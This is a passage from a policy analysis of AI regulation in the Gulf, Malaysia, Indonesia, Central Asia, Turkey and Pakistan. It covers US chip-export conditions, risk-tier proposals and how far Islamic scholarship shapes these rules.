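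The Commerce Department made its approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not list them in its statement. Its export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, said it would monitor compliance (Pietsch, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*, 2025). According to AI Spectrum India's *G42 receives U.S. approval for advanced AI chip exports*, G42 runs its chips under a compliance system that it calls a Regulated Technology Environment and that was approved under American guidelines. Such systems must meet conditions on physical security, cybersecurity and the diversion of chips to other users, according to *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) by the law firm Morgan Lewis.

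In July 2026 Washington relaxed the controls for some buyers in the UAE. Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* corrects reports that controlled goods, including advanced computing hardware, no longer need licences there. The rule itself, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), keeps the licence requirement for advanced chips but exempts named recipients:

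- UAE government agencies, though not state-owned corporations or government contractors;
- G42 and Core42, a G42 company;
- eight American companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle, and their subsidiaries.

An exporter needs a licence unless the final recipient and every end user of the shipment are on the list. The exemption for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless the American authorities decide otherwise. The two companies must apply for renewed approval if they have not "become U.S. companies" by that date. Morgan Lewis points out that the rule does not define this phrase.

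In practice, the American conditions on chip exports work as binding law for Gulf data centres, even though American officials can't legislate for Abu Dhabi. They can penalise an exporter, refuse the next shipment or remove a company from the list, and they keep an export control officer in the UAE. A developer that ignored the UAE Charter would face no legal penalty under it, but G42 could lose the chips its business depends on if it let some reach a Chinese buyer.

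US conditions on chip exports to the UAE protect American interests. The July rule covers who receives the chips and whether they could be diverted or misused, but it doesn't require G42 to test a hiring system for bias or tell residents that software has assessed them. The UAE has also had to reaffirm a promise to match its domestic AI investments with investments in American infrastructure, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026).

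Saudi Arabia did not receive the same treatment as the UAE in July, but Morgan Lewis expects the UAE rule to be a template if other Gulf states receive it. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) had already described the November 2025 approvals as a regulatory precedent.

Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the July US export rule and called on the commerce secretary to testify about its risks to national security. Officials had promised to "favorably review" applications involving MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment firm. MGX had used a digital currency linked to President Trump's family to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, called some commentary on the rule "inaccurate", and the company argued that the rule would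 strengthen AI security (Combs, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*, 2026).

Gulf states' access to chips could shrink again. Hancock reports that in November 2026 members of Congress were trying to add several chip-control bills to the annual defence bill. Gulf governments have little say in that decision, although it could determine how much computing power their data centres have.

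### Islamic influence on the Emirati and Saudi principles

The UAE Charter shows little evidence of Islamic influence on the three tests. Its official summary cites no Islamic source and doesn't describe the drafting, so it doesn't show whether religious scholars took part. Most of the charter's twelve principles have close counterparts in UNESCO or OECD texts.

Two of the UAE's principles are less familiar. "Technological excellence" commits the country to seeking global leadership in AI, which is an economic goal rather than a moral limit. "Peaceful coexistence with AI" echoes the language the UAE uses about relations between religions, but the summary explains it in terms of well-being, human security and fundamental rights. Both principles may pass the third test, since secular models lack them in this form, but neither needs an Islamic explanation.

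The Saudi principles do slightly better on the first test and no better on the others. Their Islamic justification did not appear until the 2026 risk framework, and secular texts already covered the same content. SDAIA held a public consultation before issuing the final version of the principles, so religious scholars could have commented, but there is no known record that any did.

Qatar's strategy refers directly to religion, requiring the country's AI framework to be "consistent with Qatari social, cultural, and religious norms". This requirement could give scholars real influence if the government asked them to review AI rules, but officials could also satisfy it by just blocking a few offensive images. The sentence does not specify who decides what those norms require.

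The UAE's new decree-law may limit scholars' freedom to rule on AI, because licensed muftis there are barred from issuing fatwas on matters that existing laws regulate. A mufti who said that a federal ministry should not use a particular AI system could now be breaking that rule. Before December 2026, no federal law covered the subject.

### Surveillance and rights

Albous and colleagues warn that non-binding principles can become "ethicswashing", in which a government advertises high ethical standards without enforcing them. The danger is greatest when the government itself uses AI. The UAE's 2021 data protection law imposes duties on private businesses, but it does not apply to government authorities that process personal data or to data that security and judicial bodies hold.

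Mazzetti, Perlroth and Bergman reported in The New York Times in December 2019 that American officials believed the UAE government was using ToTok, a popular messaging app, to track users' conversations and movements. The app's makers denied it, and the UAE's telecoms regulator replied that the country's laws prohibit unlawful interception. Outsiders cannot easily verify such a reply when the state investigates itself.

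Saudi Arabia's main weakness is its lack of an independent regulator. The Saudi Data and AI Authority promotes AI, writes the ethics principles, measures how well organisations follow them and enforces the data law. The crown prince, who is also prime minister, chairs it. A resident who objected to government face recognition would have to complain to one state body about another, and both answer to him. The human rights commission of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation had asked member states to consider independent bodies for this kind of complaint.

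The Saudi government can point to its data law and to the UNESCO-sponsored International Center for AI Research and Ethics in Riyadh. The cabinet approved the centre's statute in August 2026 (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Saudi Cabinet Establishes Legal Framework*, 2026). But SDAIA works closely with the centre on its development, and ethics research is no substitute for the power to order police to switch off their cameras.

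Both governments could also argue that flexible guidance suits a technology that changes every few months, and that a badly drafted statute would be hard to correct. These are reasonable arguments for governing a start-up's chatbot through guidance, but they are much weaker for police surveillance, because the people affected can't choose another provider.

Privacy "remains a top priority" for the UAE, according to the official summary of its charter. The December decree-law gives this commitment more substance. Someone refused a permit by a federal ministry could learn that AI had helped prepare the refusal, and then challenge it. The law offers much less to someone whom cameras track for months but about whom no official makes a decision, because the duty to inform people applies only to decisions and procedures with legal consequences.

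## How Malaysia and Indonesia are writing AI rules

Malaysia and Indonesia are trying to write AI rules that bind private companies as well as the state, which the Gulf states have mostly avoided. Malaysia plans an act of parliament. Indonesia's government has drafted two presidential regulations, one on AI ethics and one containing a national roadmap, and members of parliament now want a full law. None of these was in force in early December 2026.

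Malaysia and Indonesia rely for now on voluntary AI guidance that carries no penalties. Malaysia's science ministry published guidelines in September 2024, and Indonesia's communications ministry issued a circular in December 2023 asking companies to follow nine values, including inclusivity, transparency and data protection. Both governments can still act under older laws, as they did in January 2026 when they blocked the chatbot Grok.

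### Sorting AI by risk

Malaysia and Indonesia both want to regulate AI by risk tier, with heavier duties for systems that could do more harm. This lets regulators spend their time on hospital systems instead of spam filters. The European Union's AI Act, the best-known law of this kind, bans a short list of practices, sets strict requirements for a longer list of high-risk uses and leaves most other software alone.

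Legislators must choose a basis for classifying AI systems by risk, such as use or capability. Under a use-based law, the same language model is low-risk when it writes menus and high-risk when it decides which patients a doctor sees first. A law based on capability would treat a model that can write working malware as dangerous even before anyone uses it.

Malaysia's government has proposed letting its regulator set requirements for classes of AI systems based on their capabilities, with developers mainly responsible for meeting them. BSA (2026), a software industry association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, objects that this would burden many harmless applications. It wants the law to cover only specified high-risk uses, such as decisions on jobs, credit and healthcare. That approach is reasonable for ordinary business software but poorly suited to frontier risk, because a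 model that can help someone make a weapon can do so regardless of the use its seller intended.

### Malaysia's consultation paper

Malaysia's National AI Office published a consultation paper on an AI Governance Bill on 10 July 2026 and took comments until the end of the month. The bill would cover AI systems that companies sell, design or use in Malaysia. It would also cover any system used by an organisation established there, even if the system runs on servers abroad.

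According to Baker McKenzie, the proposal is based on two roles, developer and deployer. A developer is anyone who materially shapes what a system can do, including a company that adapts or modifies someone else's model. A deployer decides whether, where and how to use the system. An organisation can be both, and its responsibility increases with its control.

Developers and deployers would have to show "due regard" for five principles, which means applying them actively and in proportion to a system's possible effects:

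1. Human dignity, which rules out placing important decisions entirely beyond human review.
2. Transparency and explainability.
3. Accountability, which must rest with identifiable people and never with the AI system.
4. Safety and security, including precautions before harm occurs.
5. Responsible data governance.

The paper then lists four kinds of harm: death, bodily injury, unlawful deprivation of a fundamental liberty under the Federal Constitution, and contravention of any written law. Rahmat Lim & Partners (2026), a Malaysian law firm, describes the list as non-exhaustive. The three tiers depend on these harms.

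| Tier | Systems in it | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Those that someone develops or deploys with intent to cause harm | A ban |
| High risk | Those that create a risk of harm without any such intent | Duties on risk assessment, documentation, internal controls, human oversight, monitoring and mitigation |
| Low risk | Those with no foreseeable material harm | Due regard for the principles, and lighter compliance |

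To judge a risk, regulators would consider how likely the harm is, how severe it would be, how many people it would affect, how long it would last and whether anyone could undo it.

A new Central AI Authority would maintain this framework, investigate incidents and help organisations comply. It could delegate powers to existing regulators as "sectoral leads", so the central bank might supervise AI in finance. It could also run or oversee sandboxes, in which companies test products under supervision before the full rules apply.

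Developers and deployers would report AI incidents, including near misses, and members of the public could complain directly to the authority. A report should describe the incident, any foreseeable harm, the cause if known, and what the organisation did to contain and repair the damage. BSA objects that the duty seems to apply to every tier and that the paper sets no thresholds or deadlines. Near-miss reports are useful because they can alert the regulator to a fault before it injures anyone. But without a threshold, the authority could receive thousands of reports of trivial errors, such as a chatbot misstating a shop's opening hours.

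The paper exempts personal use and systems used solely for national defence or security, so a camera network that police use for both counter-terrorism and traffic fines would not be exempt. The personal exemption seems too wide, because a man who uses AI at home to track his former wife could say he is managing a family affair, and only other criminal laws would then apply.

### A reckless developer with good intentions

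Suppose a start-up trains a model to design vaccines and releases it to anyone who registers. The founders have not tested whether it would also help someone make a virus more dangerous. Testing would take months, and they believe that a quick release will save lives.

Because nobody intends harm, the model is high-risk rather than unacceptable, however many people it might kill, so the ban would not apply. The start-up would still have to assess and reduce the risk, and the authority could issue directions. The deputy digital minister, Wilson Ugak Kumbong, also promised in January 2026 that the bill would include a statutory duty of care, Malay Mail reported. These measures might stop the release if the start-up complied or the authority noticed in time.

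The top tier would apply to a fraudster who builds a chatbot to cheat pensioners out of a few hundred ringgit, because he intends to break a written law. This tier therefore depends on the developer's or deployer's intent, and the size of the danger matters only in the lower tiers.

An intent test has advantages, since few people would defend a system built to hurt others and a list of banned practices can go out of date. BSA argues, however, that the Penal Code already covers intentional harm, and would either delete the tier or replace it with a closed list of practices. It also asks the government to clarify that developers are not liable when third parties misuse general-purpose systems. A closed list would cover the vaccine model only if legislators had foreseen something like it. They could instead add a second criterion for the top tier, covering systems that could cause mass, irreversible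 harm and whose developers have not shown that their safeguards work.

The intent test has a parallel in Islamic law, where a maxim holds that matters are judged by their purposes. But a jurist could also use the doctrine of blocking the means to forbid the start-up's release, even while accepting that the founders meant well. Islamic law could therefore be stricter on reckless developers than the Malaysian proposal is.

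### Does "any written law" include Islamic law?

The bill's fourth harm, contravention of any written law, covers state Islamic offences unless the bill defines "written law" differently or its context rules this out. Malaysian states pass their Islamic laws as enactments, and the Interpretation Acts 1948 and 1967, which define common terms for federal statutes, include state enactments in "written law". The drafters may not have considered this effect.

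Even if the phrase covered only federal statutes, it would still include some Islamic law, because Parliament legislates on Islamic matters for Kuala Lumpur and the other federal territories. The Syariah Criminal Offences (Federal Territories) Act 1997 is one such statute.

These offences apply only to Muslims, and under the Federal Court's 2025 ruling on Sisters in Islam, a company cannot profess a faith, so a developer would rarely commit such an offence. But the consultation paper treats as a harm a contravention that an AI system may cause, and a user could be the one who commits it. Several states make it an offence for a Muslim to drink alcohol in a public place. On a literal reading, a restaurant app that recommends bars creates a risk of that offence, so its developer would owe high-risk duties even if everyone at the company were non-Muslim.

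The authority would probably avoid this result, since it could find that the app causes no "material" harm. A company could also argue that Parliament cannot use an AI statute to enforce offences that the constitution leaves to the states. BSA wants the category removed or narrowed because it could treat a breach of rules on buying office supplies like a breach of laws against bodily harm. Naming the relevant laws in the bill would deal with both problems.

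If the bill's broad wording survives, Islamic law could affect AI developers through a phrase that does not mention religion. A gazetted fatwa might also matter, since disobeying one is an offence in Selangor. But this would not show that Islamic reasoning shaped the bill, because the same phrase covers tax and traffic law.

### Malaysia's timetable

Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, said in November 2025 that drafting of the AI governance bill was in its final phase, according to The Star's *AI Governance Bill imminent* (2025). Three months later, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament that the bill was still at an early drafting stage and that a select committee would examine it, Malay Mail reported. BSA described even the July consultation as taking place before drafting.

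The consultancy Access Partnership expected Malaysia's AI governance bill to reach parliament in November or December (*Malaysia's proposed AI Governance Bill*, 2026). In September the minister allowed for a delay until the first quarter of 2027 (The Star, *AI Governance Bill expected to be tabled in Parliament by Q1 2027*, 2026). By 5 October he expected to table it early in 2027 (The Star, *Gobind*, 2026), and on 28 October officials were still drafting it (Astro Awani, *RUU Tadbir Urus AI tangani risiko autonomi, penyalahgunaan identiti*).

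The content is also still changing. On 24 November the minister told parliament that the government was developing crisis protocols and mandatory responses for high-risk AI, including chatbots that children may become emotionally dependent on. Xinhua's *Malaysia considering measures, response mechanism for high-risk AI, says official* (2026) adds that the incident reports would work alongside the existing channels of the health ministry and the ministry for women, family and community development.

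### Indonesia's presidential regulations

The Indonesian draft on AI ethics also uses risk tiers, but organisations would assess their own systems. They would have two years to prepare, and the draft does not include a full system of sanctions. The companion regulation would give legal standing to a roadmap for developing AI in Indonesia. The draft roadmap that the communications ministry published for comment in August 2025 included a proposal for a sovereign AI fund.

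Self-assessment is cheap for a government with few inspectors, and a hospital often knows better than an official in Jakarta how its staff use a diagnostic tool. But a company saves money by classifying its product as low-risk, and without serious penalties it loses little if the classification is wrong.

The sanctions are weak partly because the government chose to issue a presidential regulation. Such a regulation can bind ministries and give companies duties, but it can't create a new crime. Under Indonesia's 2011 law on lawmaking, national criminal penalties must come from a statute, which needs parliament's agreement.

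Indonesia's government has also been slow to finish its AI rules. In June 2026 it was preparing a presidential regulation, which Harian Jogja's *Regulasi AI Disiapkan, Pemerintah Dorong Produktivitas Digital RI* (2026) linked to raising productivity. It was still preparing the roadmap and the ethics rules in July, according to CNN Indonesia's *Pemerintah Siapkan Perpres hingga Etika AI* (2026), and on 20 October, according to Liputan6's *Indonesia Siapkan Aturan Etika AI dan Peta Jalan Nasional* (2026). Searches found no report that President Prabowo Subianto has signed either regulation.

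In November parliament's Commission I, which handles defence, foreign affairs and communications, proposed an AI bill for the 2027 legislative programme. The commission wants Indonesia to catch up with neighbouring countries' regulation, according to Putra's *Komisi I DPR Usulkan RUU Kecerdasan Artifisial Masuk Prolegnas 2027* (2026). A place on the programme would only put the bill in line for debate, and many listed bills go undebated for years. The proposal may delay the presidential regulations further if officials wait for the statute, which would rank above them.

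Indonesian leaders agree that AI must stay under control, but they mean different things by "control". The communications minister, Meutya Hafid, said in October that AI development must remain in Indonesia's control. President Prabowo called for human control at the ASEAN-Japan summit in November (Putra, *Di KTT ASEAN-Jepang, Prabowo Tekankan AI Harus dalam Kendali Manusia*, 2026). A ministry that rented an American model and had a clerk check every answer would meet the president's standard more easily than the minister's.

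### One benefit-screening tool under both drafts

Suppose a welfare agency buys an AI tool to screen claims for cash support. The tool compares each application with tax, vehicle and electricity records and estimates how likely the household is to be ineligible. The agency refuses every claim that scores above a set threshold.

Of 100,000 claims received in a year, 5,000 are ineligible. The tool catches 4,000 of those, but it also flags 3% of the 95,000 eligible households, or 2,850. About two in five of the families it refuses therefore qualify for support. One of them is a widow whose late husband's van is still registered at her address, which the tool counts as hidden wealth.

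In Malaysia, the supplier would be a developer and the agency a deployer. If the agency's own staff retrained the tool on local records, the agency would become a developer too. The listed exemptions don't cover government bodies, so the agency would apparently have to comply. This would go further than Malaysia's data protection act, which excludes the federal and state governments.

The tool's risk tier is less obvious. Access Partnership reports that the consultation paper mentions "welfare determination" as a relevant use, which points to high risk. But the widow's loss does not fit neatly into the list of harms. She has not died or been injured. The constitution protects equality, so she might have a case if the tool had refused people because of their race or sex, but it made a mistake about a van. If she had claimed a pension under Malaysia's social security act, a wrongful refusal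 could break that law. Much other cash aid comes from government programmes that give nobody a statutory right to payment, so the poorest claimants could be the least protected under the bill's definition of harm.

A direct reference to the loss of essential income would close this gap. The EU's AI Act already classifies tools used to decide eligibility for essential public benefits as high-risk, without requiring anyone to show that a refusal would break a law.

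If Malaysia's authority treated the tool as high-risk, the agency would have to document it, monitor its errors and provide human oversight. Refusing claims automatically, with no possibility of review, would breach the dignity principle. The widow could complain to the authority, which could investigate and recommend a correction. If a clerk noticed the van problem before the agency sent a refusal, that should also lead to a report, since near misses count.

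In Indonesia, the agency would do its own assessment of the tool. An honest official might put it in a high tier because poor families depend on the money. Another might call it an office aid because the law still makes the agency responsible for each refusal. Without a full sanctions regime, the second official would risk little. The agency could also keep refusing claims in the same way during the two-year preparation period.

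An older Indonesian law may help the widow more. The Personal Data Protection Law of 2022, which also applies to public bodies, lets people object to decisions based solely on automated processing when these have legal consequences or a significant effect on them. But a clerk's hasty approval could weaken this right, as it could the UAE's decree-law, because the decision would no longer be "solely" automated.

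Religious scholars would have more to contribute if the money were zakat, the alms tax. The Quran (9:60) names eight categories of people who may receive it, including the poor and those in debt. A programmer building a screening tool for a zakat fund would need to know whether a family that owns a van still counts as poor, and whether every kind of debt qualifies. Jurists have debated such questions for centuries. In Malaysia, the constitution gives the states power over zakat, and state Islamic councils distribute it, so it is unclear whether a federal AI authority could require a council to change its software.

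### Anwar's claim of a more moral approach

Anwar told parliament in February 2026 that Malaysia would pay special attention to citizens' rights and to moral and ethical questions when considering AI risks. He contrasted this with Western practice, which he thought focused on technical and legal matters, according to The Sun Daily's *AI Governance Bill to prioritise ethics, accountability* (2026).

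The consultation paper, published five months later, does not support the contrast. Its four harms are physical or legal, and none is distinctively Islamic. Death and bodily injury correspond to the protection of life, one of the aims of Islamic law, but the list has no separate entries for property or the other aims. If a faulty trading program lost a family's savings, the loss would count only if the program broke a law or the authority added to the list, which it is free to do.

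Western rules also contain more moral judgement than Anwar suggested. The EU, for example, bans certain kinds of social scoring and forbids systems that exploit people's age, disability or poverty in ways likely to cause them serious harm.

Anwar did not call his approach Islamic, and his other main example in that debate was fairness to artists and writers whose work companies use to train AI. His supporters could point to the dignity principle, under which AI governance must not reduce people to "mere data points", and to the minister's concern about children's attachment to chatbots, but European and American politicians share these concerns. The select committee could still add moral harms.

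### Malaysia on the three tests

Neither Baker McKenzie nor Rahmat Lim & Partners mentions an Islamic source in its detailed account of the consultation paper. The paper's structure resembles the EU's, though CyberPeace's *Malaysia's First AI Law Is Coming. Here's What's Actually in It* calls the resemblance "more skeletal than skin deep", partly because the EU requires more checks before a high-risk system goes on sale. The intent-based top tier differs from the EU model, so it passes the third test in a narrow sense. But criminal law everywhere uses intent, so the drafters did not need an Islamic maxim to think of it.

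The evidence on who drafted the proposal also suggests that it was not religious scholars. In March 2026, the *Request for Proposal (RFP)* from MyDIGITAL, a government body, invited bids from consultants to help with the drafting, supported by a law firm. The consultants needed experience in AI governance and comparisons with foreign law, and were to consult government agencies, regulators, industry, academics and civil society. The RFP names no religious body, though a religious department could take part as a government agency. Anyone could comment in July, but no submission from a religious body has turned up.

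Islamic scholars may have a better chance to shape AI rules once the law is in force. Malaysia's central bank has a Shariah Advisory Council, whose rulings bind Islamic banks. If the central bank became the sectoral lead for finance, the council could rule on whether a bank may let an AI agent make a sharia-compliant loan. Banking law would make that ruling binding, so the AI statute would not need to mention Islam.

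### Pancasila and Indonesia's Muslim organisations

Indonesian officials often present AI ethics as an application of Pancasila, the state's five founding principles: belief in the one God, humanity, national unity, democracy through deliberation, and social justice. The country's 2020 AI strategy called for ethics in line with Pancasila.

A basis in Pancasila is weak evidence of Islamic influence. Indonesian law makes Pancasila the source of all state law, so every regulation formally rests on it. The founders also chose a first principle that followers of other religions could accept. An earlier version, the Jakarta Charter of June 1945, would have obliged Muslims to follow sharia. The founders removed that obligation in August, the day after independence, to keep the support of Christians in the east of the country.

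An official could still cite the first principle to restrict a chatbot that mocks belief in God, a restriction that would be harder to justify under a strictly secular constitution. The first principle is much less useful for the benefit-screening tool, where the widow can make a better argument, without any religious premise, from the fifth principle, social justice.

The Indonesian Ulema Council could have brought more specific Islamic reasoning into the drafts, as could Nahdlatul Ulama and Muhammadiyah, mass movements that run schools, universities and hospitals. There is no known record that any of the three helped write the two presidential regulations. The council's statements on AI and Nahdlatul Ulama's ruling on religious questions advise believers and don't propose duties for companies.

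Indonesian law already gives Islamic jurists a formal role in other fields. Under the 2008 law on Islamic banking, banks must follow sharia principles as set out in the Ulema Council's fatwas, which the banking regulator turns into binding rules. The 2014 halal law also gave the council a part in deciding whether products are halal. Legislators could have given it a similar role in reviewing AI tools that offer religious advice, but none of the AI drafts is known to include such a clause.

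The movements might have more effect as customers. Muhammadiyah, for example, runs more than a hundred universities. If it required suppliers of exam-marking software to let students appeal to a lecturer, companies would have a commercial reason to comply before any regulation took effect. The software would be the same whether Muhammadiyah justified the requirement by trusteeship or by ordinary fairness.

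The AI law proposed in Indonesia's parliament would also give Nahdlatul Ulama and Muhammadiyah a new opportunity to influence AI rules. Legislators hold public hearings on bills and often invite religious organisations to speak. Two parties in parliament also have roots in these movements, the National Awakening Party in Nahdlatul Ulama and the National Mandate Party in Muhammadiyah. Officials can complete a presidential regulation without hearings or discussion in parliament.

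## AI rules in Turkey, Iran, Pakistan, Egypt and Central Asia

Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan and Turkey are secular republics. Egypt's constitution makes the principles of sharia the main source of legislation, Pakistan's requires laws to conform to Islam, and Iran's lets clerics block bills. If a state's formal relation to Islam determined its AI rules, Iran, Pakistan and Egypt should have clearly different rules from the secular republics.

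Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan have binding AI laws, while Turkey, Iran, Pakistan and Egypt rely mainly on plans and policies. Islamic scholarship mostly does not shape these rules. Iran is the only one of the six countries where clerics are known to have had a formal role in approving the main AI text.

### Kazakhstan's AI law

President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev signed Kazakhstan's AI law on 17 November 2025. According to Khamidullina, it took effect on 18 January 2026 and was the first dedicated AI statute in the Eurasian Economic Union, a trade bloc that includes Russia. The law assigns supervision to an "authorized body". This appears to be the Ministry of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Development, which The Caspian Post's *Kazakhstan Adopts its First AI Law* cites as its source.

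Article 17 of the Republic of Kazakhstan's *On Artificial Intelligence* (2025) bans systems that have any of seven capabilities:

- manipulating people so that they cannot make informed decisions;
- exploiting someone's age, disability or social status to cause harm;
- scoring people over time by their behaviour or personal traits, unless another law allows it;
- processing personal data unlawfully;
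- using biometric data to infer race, politics or religion in order to discriminate;
- detecting emotions without consent, unless another law allows it;
- creating and distributing output that Kazakh law prohibits.

Most of these bans have counterparts in the EU's AI Act. The ban on detecting emotions is wider than the EU's, which covers only workplaces and schools. But Kazakhstan's parliament could pass another law allowing the state to use social scoring or emotion detection. The list also leaves out the EU's limits on live face recognition by police.

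The ban on prohibited output is the hardest to apply. Almost any general-purpose chatbot can write something that Kazakh law forbids, so a literal reading would outlaw nearly all of them. Officials will more likely expect companies to filter output, since Article 21 separately makes owners responsible for keeping it lawful.

The law also sorts systems into three risk tiers, according to what would happen if they stopped working. A program that controls a city's water supply is high-risk because its failure could cause an emergency. Software that ranks job applicants would probably fall into a lower tier, because a company could read applications by hand instead. But this software may do the most harm while it is working, by rejecting qualified women. The EU treats hiring tools as high-risk for this reason.

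Owners of AI systems in Kazakhstan classify their own systems. They must also manage risks throughout a system's life, consider foreseeable misuse and update their assessment at least once a year. If they find a risk that the system will do something on the banned list, they must act immediately, shutting it down if necessary. These duties partly make up for the weak tiers, but only owners who want their systems on an official list of trusted high-risk systems must get an outside audit.

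A second classification is based on autonomy. In a low-autonomy system a person always makes the final choice, in a medium-autonomy system a person can correct or cancel the machine's decision, and in a high-autonomy system nobody can. An earlier draft would have banned fully autonomous systems, according to Tengrinews' *Kazakhstan to ban creation of fully autonomous AI*. The final law leaves the rules for highly autonomous systems to other legislation. Article 8 still requires owners and users to keep continuous control according to their role, which would be difficult with a system whose decisions nobody can reverse.

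Companies must tell users when AI produces their goods or services. Anyone distributing synthetic images, audio or text must add a machine-readable mark and an easily noticed warning. Users can ask for an explanation of results that affect their rights, and can refuse to deal with an AI system unless a law requires them to.

The law fails the first two tests of influence because it rests on the constitution and cites no Islamic source, and there is no known record of religious scholars helping to write it. Its autonomy tiers pass the third test in a narrow sense because they have no direct counterpart in the EU Act, but engineers have long graded self-driving cars in a similar way. Article 6 forbids discrimination by religious affiliation, which protects Christians and atheists as much as Muslims.

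### Uzbekistan's amendments

Uzbekistan added AI rules to existing laws. Law No. 1115, which President Shavkat Mirziyoyev signed on 21 January 2026, amends the law "On Informatization" to define AI, set general principles for its use and clarify the powers of the state body in charge, according to gov.uz's *Liability Established for the Illegal Processing of Personal Data Using Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Kun.uz's *Uzbekistan tightens oversight of AI with penalties for data misuse* (2026) reports that unlawful processing of personal data with AI now carries administrative penalties.

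The most important provision for citizens, reported in Qalampir.uz's *Official*, bars anyone from basing a legally significant decision about a person's rights and freedoms solely on an AI system's conclusions. A tax office could use software to pick out a suspicious return, but an official would have to decide whether to impose a penalty. European data protection law contains a similar rule. Hasty human approval of AI conclusions could weaken both rules, as it could the Emirati decree-law.

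The severity of the penalties is less clear. Asia-Plus' *Uzbekistan to penalize abuse of artificial intelligence technologies* (November 2025) described a bill with fines of 50 to 100 "basic calculation units" (the unit in which Uzbek law sets fines), up to 15 days' arrest and confiscation of equipment. The bill also required labels on AI-generated content. Parliament may have changed these terms before the president signed the law.

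Uzbekistan's AI law does not pass any of the three tests, because no report of the law mentions an Islamic source or a religious drafter, and its main rules have secular counterparts. Its aims include protecting life, health, freedom, honour and dignity, according to Dunyo's *Uzbekistan Enacts Law Regulating the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Life and honour also appear on jurists' lists of the aims of Islamic law, but civil codes across the former Soviet Union protect "honour and dignity" too, mainly against defamation, so the phrase need not come from Islamic law.

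### Turkey's action plan and its unfinished bills

Turkey has a detailed AI plan but no general AI statute. The *Türkiye Artificial Intelligence Action Plan (2026–2030)* took effect on 18 August 2026 through a presidential circular, according to Moroğlu Arseven's *The Presidential Circular on the Türkiye Artificial Intelligence Action Plan Was Published*. A circular gives instructions to ministries but does not let a regulator fine a company. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Türkiye* classifies the country's AI strategy and action plans as non-binding soft law.

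The president chairs a National AI Board, which sets priorities and settles disputes between agencies. The industry ministry runs the programme office. A separate ethics board will write guidance and pass on citizens' complaints, but only the existing sector regulators will be able to inspect or punish anyone.

Turkey's AI action plan, *Türkiye Yapay Zekâ Eylem Planı* (Sanayi ve Teknoloji Bakanlığı, 2026), promises a legal and ethical framework that takes account of the EU's risk-based approach. Its "high-impact" category covers health, education, employment, social assistance, credit, biometric recognition, policing and justice, as well as systems that directly affect children or vulnerable groups.

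If Turkey's state employment agency bought software to rank job seekers, the plan would call for an extended assessment of the software's effects, a short public description known as a model card, and a detailed technical file for regulators. Technical evaluators would also test the software's safety and performance before launch and at each major update. This is stricter than Kazakhstan's treatment of the same software. But the plan's first-year target is to require the assessment and model card only for new government systems, so a private recruiter using identical software might face no such requirement until parliament passes a law.

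Parliament has received at least five AI bills since June 2024. The broadest would require risk assessments and the registration of high-risk systems, with fines for breaches, according to AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Law Proposal (Turkish Parliament)* (2024). The others are narrower:

- A July 2025 bill sets separate penalties for users and developers (CBC Law Firm's *The Artificial Intelligence Bill of Law Is on the Agenda*).
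- A bill of November 2025 would amend the penal code and the internet law to cover AI-generated content (Gide's *Draft Law on Measures Concerning AI-Generated Content*).
- In January 2026 a bill proposed making platforms answer for unauthorised deepfakes under the data protection law (CMS's *Türkiye proposes amendment to data protection law introducing platform liability*).
- Since June 2026 parliament has had a bill for a fund to help society adapt to automation (Digital Policy Alert's *Law on Establishment of the Artificial Intelligence, Automation and Social Transformation Adaptation* (2026)).

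None is known to have become law. Turkish authorities can still use older laws, as they did against the chatbot Grok in 2025.

A parliamentary commission's 860-page draft report also calls for a Turkish AI law and a national AI authority, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye’s parliamentary commission calls for new AI laws to lead globally*. The Turkish engineers' and architects' union, TMMOB (2026), objected that the commission had looked at AI mainly in terms of growth, competitiveness and administrative efficiency. It wanted more attention to working conditions, privacy, gender, peace and public oversight. These objections are secular, but a Muslim ethicist might criticise the same omissions.

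President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's foreword to the action plan comes closest to religious language. He writes that in "our" idea of civilisation, knowledge cannot be separated from wisdom or progress from morality. He also traces Turkish science back to al-Jazari, a medieval Muslim engineer. The foreword expresses this idea of civilisation through general values such as human dignity, justice and privacy, though many readers will associate the word with Islam. Turkey's secular constitution would not allow him to be much more explicitly religious.

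The plan passes none of the three tests. Its regulatory provisions draw on the EU and contain no religious duty. In describing how it was drafted, the industry minister mentioned workshops with nearly 500 professionals and more than 2,200 proposals from the public, but no religious body. The Presidency of Religious Affairs could still join the ethics board, which has seats for public institutions, but the board's guidance is not binding.

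### Pakistan's national policy

Pakistan's cabinet approved the country's first national AI policy in July 2025. The policy directs government spending and programmes but does not create offences or fines. An AI Council oversees the policy and a plan that assigns tasks, according to Arab News' *Pakistan approves AI Policy 2025 to create jobs for youth*.

The *National Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2025) of Pakistan's Ministry of IT & Telecom is most precise about money and training. A new National AI Fund should permanently receive at least 30% of the research budget of Ignite, a state technology fund. A committee should oversee the spending and give priority to research with commercial potential. The government also aims to train 200,000 people a year in AI. The policy's ethical objectives of fairness, transparency, accountability and respect for human rights are much vaguer. When the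 cabinet approved the policy, the data protection act it refers to was still a draft.

Islam is Pakistan's state religion, the Council of Islamic Ideology advises on whether laws conform to it, and the Federal Shariat Court can strike down many laws that do not. Very little of this religious influence appears in the country's AI policy, whose ethical objectives cite UNESCO's recommendation and the UN's development goals. The objectives also call for preserving "cultural identity" by promoting "local narratives", which could include religious or secular material.

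The drafting committee's members came from ministries, universities, technology bodies and private organisations. Its chair, Salman (2025), in *How AI Policy 2025 can shape a digital future for all*, lists government, technology firms, academia, civil society and the armed forces as participants, but not religious scholars. Religious groups might count as civil society, but the ministry's list of committee members includes none. The policy therefore fails the first two tests, and its cultural objective is too general to pass the third. Pakistan has taken a more distinctive position abroad, campaigning for a ban on autonomous weapons.

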